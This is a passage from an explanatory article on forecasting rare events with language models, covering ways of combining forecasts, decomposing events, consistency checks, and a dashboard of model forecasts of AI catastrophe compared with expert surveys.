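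Averaging the log odds makes more sense if all ten runs have the same evidence and differ only through random errors of scale. The answer of 10 percent is then probably a mistake and shouldn't increase the forecast tenfold. Another advantage is that if new evidence doubles the odds in every forecast, the combined odds also double, which is not generally true of the arithmetic mean.

Software failures strengthen the case for averaging log odds. Murphy's system counts a failed run as a forecast of 50 percent. Under the arithmetic mean, one failure can turn a risk of 0.1 percent into 5 percent, as the second row of the table shows. But averaging log odds requires a floor above zero for each forecast, because a single forecast of exactly zero has log odds of minus infinity and makes the whole average zero.

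Under both the Brier and log scores, the arithmetic mean of several forecasts scores at least as well as those forecasts do on average. Murphy points out that the proof also covers mean log odds under the log score, but not under the Brier score. On his 400 questions, averaging log odds gave a small improvement but did not consistently beat the arithmetic mean. Alur and colleagues found almost no difference between the arithmetic mean (0.1140), the median (0.1138) and a mean that drops the highest and lowest forecasts (0.1142). All three beat a single forecast (0.1182). These results support averaging, but they can't show which rule is best for rare events, where the rules differ most.

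Correcting the average widens the range of possible forecasts further. In the example with one forecast of 10 percent, applying √3 to the arithmetic mean gives 0.04 percent, and applying it to the mean log odds gives about 0.0014 percent. Depending on the choice of average, with or without the correction, the same ten answers can produce forecasts more than 700 times apart.

Finding out why one run disagrees is better than combining the forecasts with a formula. Murphy describes a question about whether a map website would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. In one of five runs, the model found that the site used fixed images, which take a long time to replace, and gave 28 percent. The average was 57 percent, and the site did not make the change. In Alur and colleagues' tests, a supervising agent that searched for evidence to resolve such disagreements scored 0.1125 (lower is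 better), while one that only read the ten forecasts scored 0.1168, worse than simple averaging. When Murphy tried a supervising agent that could search, it did worse than the arithmetic mean, so the benefit may depend on the details.

### Base rates and odds

Forecasters can also try to get a better small probability from the model in the first place, for example by asking for a reference class (a set of comparable past cases) before asking for a forecast. The model should give the number of cases and the number of events, so a reader can check the base rate and see how little data it may rest on.

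In Murphy's tests, supplying base rates had a negligible effect on accuracy, partly because his system could find better data by searching. Some of the rates were very low, such as zero for whether conflict in a country would exceed ten times its usual level, and 1 percent for whether a chess player's rating would rise by at least 1 percent. The system could not have made full use of these low rates because it could not submit forecasts below 2 percent.

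Asking for odds, such as "1 in X", lets a model that tends to answer in whole numbers express very small probabilities. It may also change the estimate itself, since the format and its examples changed the public's estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000. Asking for odds and a percentage in separate conversations would show whether the two agree. Unfamiliar scales can also cause errors. When Murphy asked a model for the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one outcome, the answers were exaggerated and often had the wrong sign.

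Plain questions seem to work better than elaborate ones. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models forecast less accurately when the request was framed as fiction. With that framing, two Claude Sonnet models assigned a probability of about 50 percent to events that happened 80 percent of the time. The models looked reasonably well calibrated when they gave an event less than a 10 percent chance, but that range includes both 9 percent and 0.1 percent, so the result may not hold for the rarest events.

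### Breaking an event into steps

A very unlikely event can be easier to estimate when broken into a chain of more likely ones. Suppose a model estimates a 20 percent chance that criminals develop a powerful new cyberweapon this year, a 10 percent chance that they then use it against a major target, a 10 percent chance that the defences then fail, and a 5 percent chance that the damage then exceeds $220 billion. Multiplying the four estimates gives a 0.01 percent chance of the whole chain happening.

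Decomposing an event into steps can limit the effect of hedging. If the model adds two percentage points to the probability of each step, the product rises from 0.01 percent to 0.022 percent. Adding two points directly to the 0.01 percent would give 2.01 percent, which is 201 times the original. Most of the steps also have probabilities in a range where developers have enough outcomes to test the model's calibration.

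But errors multiply along the chain when a model consistently errs in one direction. If each of the four estimates is 1.5 times too high, the product is about five times too high, and with eight steps it would be about 26 times too high. Independent errors partly cancel, so a typical error of a factor of 1.5 in each of four steps leads to a typical error of about a factor of 2.25 in the product.

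Each probability must also be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose two safeguards each fail 1 percent of the time. If they fail independently, both fail in 0.01 percent of cases. If whatever disables the first also disables the second 30 percent of the time, both fail in 0.3 percent of cases, 30 times as often. The chain also covers only one route to the disaster, so a forecaster who ignores other routes will underestimate the disaster's probability.

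Murphy's study came closest to testing the decomposition of an event when it had a model assess the evidence from each search separately. After each search, the model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical they would be if it were not. A program converted the two ratings into a likelihood ratio and used it to update the forecast. On 80 questions, the best version of this method scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, compared with 70.4 when the model revised its own estimate after each search.

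That version worked best when the program gave each piece of evidence only 35 percent of its calculated weight, probably because search results often repeat the same information. Suppose a model starts at 5 percent and reads five articles that each seem to cut the odds to a third. Giving the articles full weight lowers the forecast to 0.02 percent, while giving them 35 percent weight lowers it to 0.8 percent. If all five articles draw on one press release, even 0.8 percent may be too low.

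### Handing the tail to a statistical model

Where good records exist, a language model could choose the data and let a program calculate the probability, using the tail formulas of extreme value theory for events more extreme than any on record. The model would then not have to invent a number such as 0.03 percent. It would still have to make choices that can greatly change the result, such as which past events are comparable and where the tail begins.

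Murphy took a simpler approach to questions about whether a French weather station would be warmer on a future date than on the forecast date. His program looked up temperatures from past years within ten days of the future date and counted how many were higher than the temperature on the forecast date. It scored 59.1 on the Brier Index, while a leading AI forecasting system scored 51.0, barely better than always answering 50 percent. Murphy found that language models handled the raw temperature data poorly, so his system didn't use them for these questions.

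Counting how often a threshold was exceeded works well for common events but not for extremes. To avoid forecasts of exactly zero, Murphy's program adds one to that count and two to the number of observations. With about 270 observations, the lowest probability it can give is about 0.4 percent (1/272). Forecasting a probability of one in 10,000 would require fitting a curve to the tail of the distribution, whose shape is uncertain.

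For numerical forecasts, *LEAP* (2026) has the language model estimate a value from each piece of evidence, but uses a fixed table to set the uncertainty according to the kind of evidence. The model's own confidence, which is unreliable, therefore doesn't determine how wide the forecast is. The estimated chance of an extreme outcome then depends heavily on the table.

When the starting forecast comes from past data, the method also discards any estimate more than four standard deviations from the starting value, treating it as a probable mistake, such as a confusion of units. Under a bell curve, only about one value in 16,000 falls that far out. But heavy-tailed quantities, such as deaths in epidemics, do so much more often, and the discarded estimate could be the first sign of a disaster. A developer forecasting such events would need to investigate these estimates before discarding them.

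## Catastrophe forecasts that cannot yet be checked

On 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of weekly disaster forecasts by language models. Its main question is how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity. Evaluators have no past outcomes from which to fit a formula for correcting the answers, and some of the deadlines are decades away. They can check whether the forecasts contradict each other and compare them with other evidence, but a forecast that passes these checks can still be wrong.

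### How the dashboard works

AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model chooses its own web searches and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The Forecasting Research Institute then publishes the median.

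Other questions cover catastrophes from any cause, human disempowerment through AI, and the total harm from AI-related incidents such as cyberattacks. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes thresholds that start at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Deaths, illness and economic damage all count toward a threshold. One is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, so $2.2 million of damage counts as much as one death, and a cyberattack that killed nobody could meet that threshold.

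The table compares the models' medians from 10 September with those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the institute surveys regularly. The experts answered similar questions in May and June 2026.

| Catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity | AIRO models | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, within 12 months | 0.01% | |
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
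| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Any cause, within 12 months | 0.04% | |
| Any cause, by 2030 | 1.1% | |
| Any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

By 2050, causes other than AI add 2.5 percentage points to the models' total and 2.2 to the experts'. Almost all of the difference between the two totals therefore comes from the estimates for AI.

The models also disagree with one another. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5 percent. If the median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, the other two models must both have given between 4.5 and 7.5 percent, which makes Opus 5 the outlier. Without Opus 5 the median would be at least 6 percent, and without GPT-6 Astra it would be at most 6 percent. Adding a new model to the ensemble can therefore change the headline figure even if nothing has happened in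 the world. Harford reported a figure below 5 percent in October, but a reader would need to run the old and new models side by side to tell whether such a fall comes from news, a change of models or chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute cites the fact that AI matches superforecasters on ForecastBench as a reason to trust the forecasts, but that result is for ordinary questions, not rare events.

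### Contradictions between forecasts

A catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity cannot be more likely than one that kills at least 1 percent, because the second category includes the first. The risk in one year also cannot exceed the risk over a decade that includes that year. AIRO's medians pass these tests, since they rise with the deadline and the medians for AI catastrophes never exceed those for catastrophes from any cause.

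A model can easily satisfy these rules by giving equal answers, such as 1 percent for every remote danger, whatever the deadline or death toll. Events that cannot happen together provide a stricter test, because their probabilities must add up. If a model gives a 1 percent chance to each of 20 possible causes of the next global catastrophe, it should give a 20 percent chance to a catastrophe from any of the 20. An answer of 1 percent would be inconsistent with its other answers.

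Forecasts for different periods also imply a yearly risk. If a model gives nuclear war a 1 percent chance in the next year, and the risk stays constant, the chance over 50 years is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

An answer of 5 percent for the 50 years is logically possible, but only if the yearly risk falls quickly. At a constant rate of decline, the risk would have to fall by about 20 percent a year, reaching roughly 0.1 percent after a decade. The model should be able to give a reason for the decline, such as a crisis that is likely to end soon.

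Uncertainty about the yearly risk is another possible reason. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that relations between the nuclear powers are unstable enough to create a 20 percent risk of war each year, and that otherwise there is no risk. The chance of war is then 1 percent in the first year and almost exactly 5 percent over 50 years. The estimated yearly risk falls because each peaceful year makes it less likely that relations are unstable. If a model cannot give a reason like this, it may be writing 1 percent for anything improbable within a year.

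The same calculation turns AIRO's medians into average yearly risks.

| Period | Caused by AI | Any cause | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| From then to the end of 2030 | 0.14% | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| 2031–2050 | 0.29% | 0.39% | 0.1% |
| 2051–2100 | 0.14% | 0.24% | 0.1% |

The forecast yearly risk from AI rises fourteenfold after the first 12 months, which rapid progress in AI could justify. The last column is harder to explain, because it implies that the risk from everything else, such as nuclear war and natural pandemics, rises sixfold in late 2027 and later falls by almost half. Part of the jump may be an artefact, since medians of separate answers do not subtract exactly. A catastrophe that begins this year might also take more than 12 months to kill a tenth of humanity. But the models may have given very low numbers for the nearest deadline just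 because it is near. The test cannot show whether the 12-month forecast is too low or the 2030 forecast is too high.

A forecast must also equal the average of the forecasts for each possible scenario, weighted by each scenario's probability. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 percent if AI progress is slow until then and 1 percent if it is rapid. If these were the only two scenarios, the overall forecast of 0.3 percent would imply a 24 percent chance of rapid progress.

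The experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1 percent with slow progress, 5 percent with rapid progress and 2 percent overall, which implies a 25 percent chance of rapid progress. Their estimates for 2100 were 2, 10 and 5 percent, which imply a 38 percent chance. The two implied chances should match, because the chance of rapid progress before 2030 cannot depend on the deadline for the catastrophe. Scenarios between slow and rapid progress could explain the difference, as could the use of medians. To find out whether the experts had made a mistake, the institute would have to ask each of them about all the scenarios.

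### How consistent language models are

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten rules of this kind into an automatic test. Their program took questions from forecasting sites and news articles, had a language model write logically related questions, and put each one to the forecaster separately. They measured a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives probability p to an event and r to its opposite, the profit is:

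−2 ln[√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r)]

A trader makes no profit when p and r, the probabilities a forecaster gives to an event and its opposite, add up to 1. A forecaster failed a check if the profit was 0.01 or more, which is about what a trader could make if p were 50 percent and r were 60 percent.

This threshold misses large relative errors when probabilities are near zero. Suppose a model gives a disaster a 0.1 percent chance of happening and a 98.9 percent chance of not happening. The second estimate implies a 1.1 percent risk, 11 times the first, but the model still passes because the guaranteed profit is only 0.005.

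OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed more than half the checks on opposites and on rewordings of the same question. It also failed 18 to 27 percent of the checks in which one event implied another. More consistent models tended to have better Brier scores, partly because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlation was as high as 0.92 for a rule about conditional probabilities, but for opposites it was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, accuracy did not reliably improve. A forecaster can pass the checks on opposites and rewordings by answering 50 percent to every question.

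Contradictions were still common in a newer model, GPT-5.1 with web search, which Yuan and colleagues tested in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. When the model gave probabilities for an event and its opposite, their sum typically differed from 100 percent by about 22 percentage points. For longer lists of alternatives, exactly one of which had to happen, the sum was typically off by about 47 points.

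To reduce these errors, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write about six related questions for each original one. GPT-5.1 forecast all the questions, original and related, and a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, learned to revise each forecast after reading the forecasts and reasoning for the whole group. Its training gave roughly equal weight to penalties for inaccuracy, contradictions and large departures from the original forecasts. On later questions from ForecastBench, the revisions improved the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1375 and reduced three measures of inconsistency by 82 to 90 percent.

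Consistency does not seem to have caused the gain in accuracy. When the researchers removed the penalty for contradictions, the Brier score improved by 9.7 percent instead of 9.3, although far more contradictions remained. When they removed GPT-5.1's reasoning, the gain shrank to 2.7 percent. When they told GPT-5.1 to make each group of forecasts fully consistent, it did so, but its Brier score worsened by 4 percent.

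Their election example helps explain why. A model gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least 1 percent of the vote, and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least 5 percent. At least one forecast must be wrong, but it is impossible to tell which from the numbers alone. Changing both to 45 percent improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50 and 40 percent. But if the true chances are 40 and 30 percent, the same change makes the first forecast wrong when it had been correct.

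A compromise between contradictory forecasts can be much more damaging when the probabilities are small. Suppose a model gives a catastrophe a 1 percent chance within one year but a 0.01 percent chance within ten. The smallest change that removes the contradiction sets both to about 0.5 percent, which raises the ten-year forecast fiftyfold. If the original ten-year forecast was correct, both forecasts are now consistent but far too high.

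If forecasts contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, but consistent forecasts can still be far too high or too low. Multiplying or dividing every yearly risk in the AIRO table by ten would not create a contradiction, and forecasts of zero for every disaster would also be consistent.

### Precursor events

Some forecasts of smaller events will resolve soon enough to score. The expert panel also estimated the probability of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050, compared with 70 percent from superforecasters and 35 percent from the public. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurs, will come by 2031, which implies about a 16 percent chance by that year. Harford sees an advantage in including smaller losses on AIRO, because people can observe them and might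 learn something about larger risks.

How much forecasters could learn from smaller AI disasters depends on how quickly the probability falls as severity rises, and nobody knows this for AI. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance by 2050 to an AI catastrophe that would kill about 800 million people, and a 62 percent chance to the smaller event, which has a threshold of 50 deaths. In Cirillo and Taleb's fit to epidemics, an event with ten times as many deaths is about a quarter as likely. If AI disasters followed that pattern from 50 deaths upward, the 62 percent estimate would imply a chance of a few thousandths of a percent for the catastrophe, several hundred times lower than the experts' 2 percent.

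The experts may still be right, since losing control of a very capable AI could be a separate mechanism with no smaller version. If so, accidents that kill 50 people are poor evidence about the catastrophe, and a model could be well calibrated on small AI incidents but wrong by a factor of 100 about the probability of the largest ones.

A warning event can also change the risk it is supposed to help measure. Some panel members expected such events to lead governments to impose protective rules before a catastrophe could happen. The same accident might therefore raise one forecaster's estimate and lower another's.

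New AI capabilities can serve as precursors too. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Evaluators can give a model that test, but they cannot easily check whether passing it makes an epidemic five times as likely. Even at 1.5 percent a year, the chance of no such epidemic in 20 years is 74 percent.

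Informative early signs are also hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that even one of the best would close only about 5 percent of the gap between worried and sceptical forecasters.

### Agreement with experts

AIRO's forecasts of an AI catastrophe are higher than the current expert panel's but very close to some older published figures. A post by the institute and Rose Hadshar gives the median forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament for an AI catastrophe of the same size.

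| Deadline | AIRO models, 2026 | AI experts, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| 2050 | 6% | 5% | 0.73% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 12% | 2.13% |

For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the tournament's experts gave a probability of 20 percent and the models gave 19 percent. The models may have reached these numbers through their own analysis, or found them in their training data or through web searches. Opus 5's much lower forecast for 2050 suggests that not every model copied the same source. If some did, their agreement with the experts provides no new evidence about the risk.

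A larger survey gives stronger evidence of repetition. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90 percent ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

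The models had no web access, but 18 percent of their explanations mentioned sources such as surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect what people have written rather than independent judgments. If so, agreement among 241 models is little better evidence than one model's answer. Copying does not easily explain why more expensive models gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0 percent at the cheapest end to 13.2 percent at the most expensive.

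AIRO always uses the most capable models, so if newer models in its ensemble tend to give higher numbers, the dashboard could show a rising risk when only the models have changed. Researchers could measure the influence of published estimates by giving the same model news articles that cite an invented expert survey, with a figure of 0.5 percent in one version and 30 percent in another. If the model's forecast moved with the invented figure, its agreement with real surveys would be little evidence of its accuracy.

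A model's agreement with experts also depends on which experts the evaluator chooses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. The 272 participants judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 without further action. A catastrophic outcome could be, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

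If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be above 85 percent. The institute's panel estimated a chance of about 16 percent by 2031 for an event with the same financial threshold and a far lower death toll. The risks are not independent, and the Delphi study included harms such as unemployment, which can build up without any single event. Even so, a model whose estimates closely matched one group's would probably be far from the other's.

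### Rewording and repetition

Kauk asked each model the same question five times and found a reliability of 0.54 for single answers, which means that nearly half the variation among them was random. Averaging the five answers raised the reliability to 0.85. The averages are precise enough to compare models, but the study used only one wording, and a different one might shift them all.

An evaluator could test this by asking AIRO's models for both percentages and odds, or by replacing "kills at least 10 percent of humanity" with "leaves at most 90 percent alive". Large differences would show that the wording affects the forecast. But a model that had memorised 10 percent as the standard answer could give it every time and pass the test, even if the true risk was one in 10,000.

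### Whether to use the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute argues that forecasts from leading models could be important to a debate in which human estimates vary widely. It notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25 percent, while its own panel puts the chance of a less severe AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2 percent. Models can answer hundreds of questions without tiring and update their answers every week.

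The institute also hopes to learn how risk depends on AI progress and policy. When each model assumed that AI would improve faster over the next six months than its own median forecast, the ensemble's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose from 0.47 to about 0.67 percent, a factor of 1.42. Philip Tetlock, who takes part in the project, has replied to Taleb that governments without explicit probabilities still rely on unstated ones. That argument also supports the project.

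The best-known case against using such numbers predates AIRO. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a probability needs a basis in either past cases or a reliable theory. Astronomers have both for asteroids, because they can count small impacts and use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of extinction from AI have neither, so their numbers are guesses. They conclude that governments should not impose burdensome restrictions on people, such as a ban on releasing open models, unless they can justify the estimate behind them.

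Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on ordinary questions cannot justify trust in forecasts of extreme risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who is identical except that they never give a forecast below 1 percent. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that the first is better under the log score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

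Those figures are too pessimistic for rare events in general. A rough calculation suggests that if both forecasters answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the log score, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events below 1 percent. An evaluator could therefore detect the second forecaster's errors with a test of only rare events, such as extreme rainfall. But there aren't a thousand comparable AI catastrophes to ask about, so the objection still holds for AIRO's main question.

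They also warn that published medians become anchors for later forecasts, so estimates may converge without new evidence. The closeness of AIRO's figures to the 2022 medians is consistent with this concern. They want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence clearly, not to stop publishing. AIRO partly does this by providing rationales and source lists, although a plausible rationale does not make a number accurate.

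One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor reply to a similar point by putting the burden of proof on those who want to limit other people's freedom. That is a political judgment about who should bear the consequences of a mistake, and better forecasting would not settle it.

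Harford doubts, for more practical reasons, that exchanging estimates of doom is a good way to start a conversation about how to regulate AI or prevent particular harms. As an analogy, he describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never considered that laptops and game consoles might supply it. The company could have forecast demand accurately and still prepared for the wrong future.

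Relying on these forecasts is easiest to defend when they all support the same decision. AIRO's lowest and highest forecasts for 2050, 1.5 and 7.5 percent, imply average yearly risks of about 0.06 and 0.32 percent. A cheap precaution that breaks even at a yearly risk of 0.01 percent would be worthwhile under all four models' forecasts, even if the lowest were six times too high. An expensive precaution that breaks even at 0.2 percent would be worthwhile under the highest forecast but not under the lowest.
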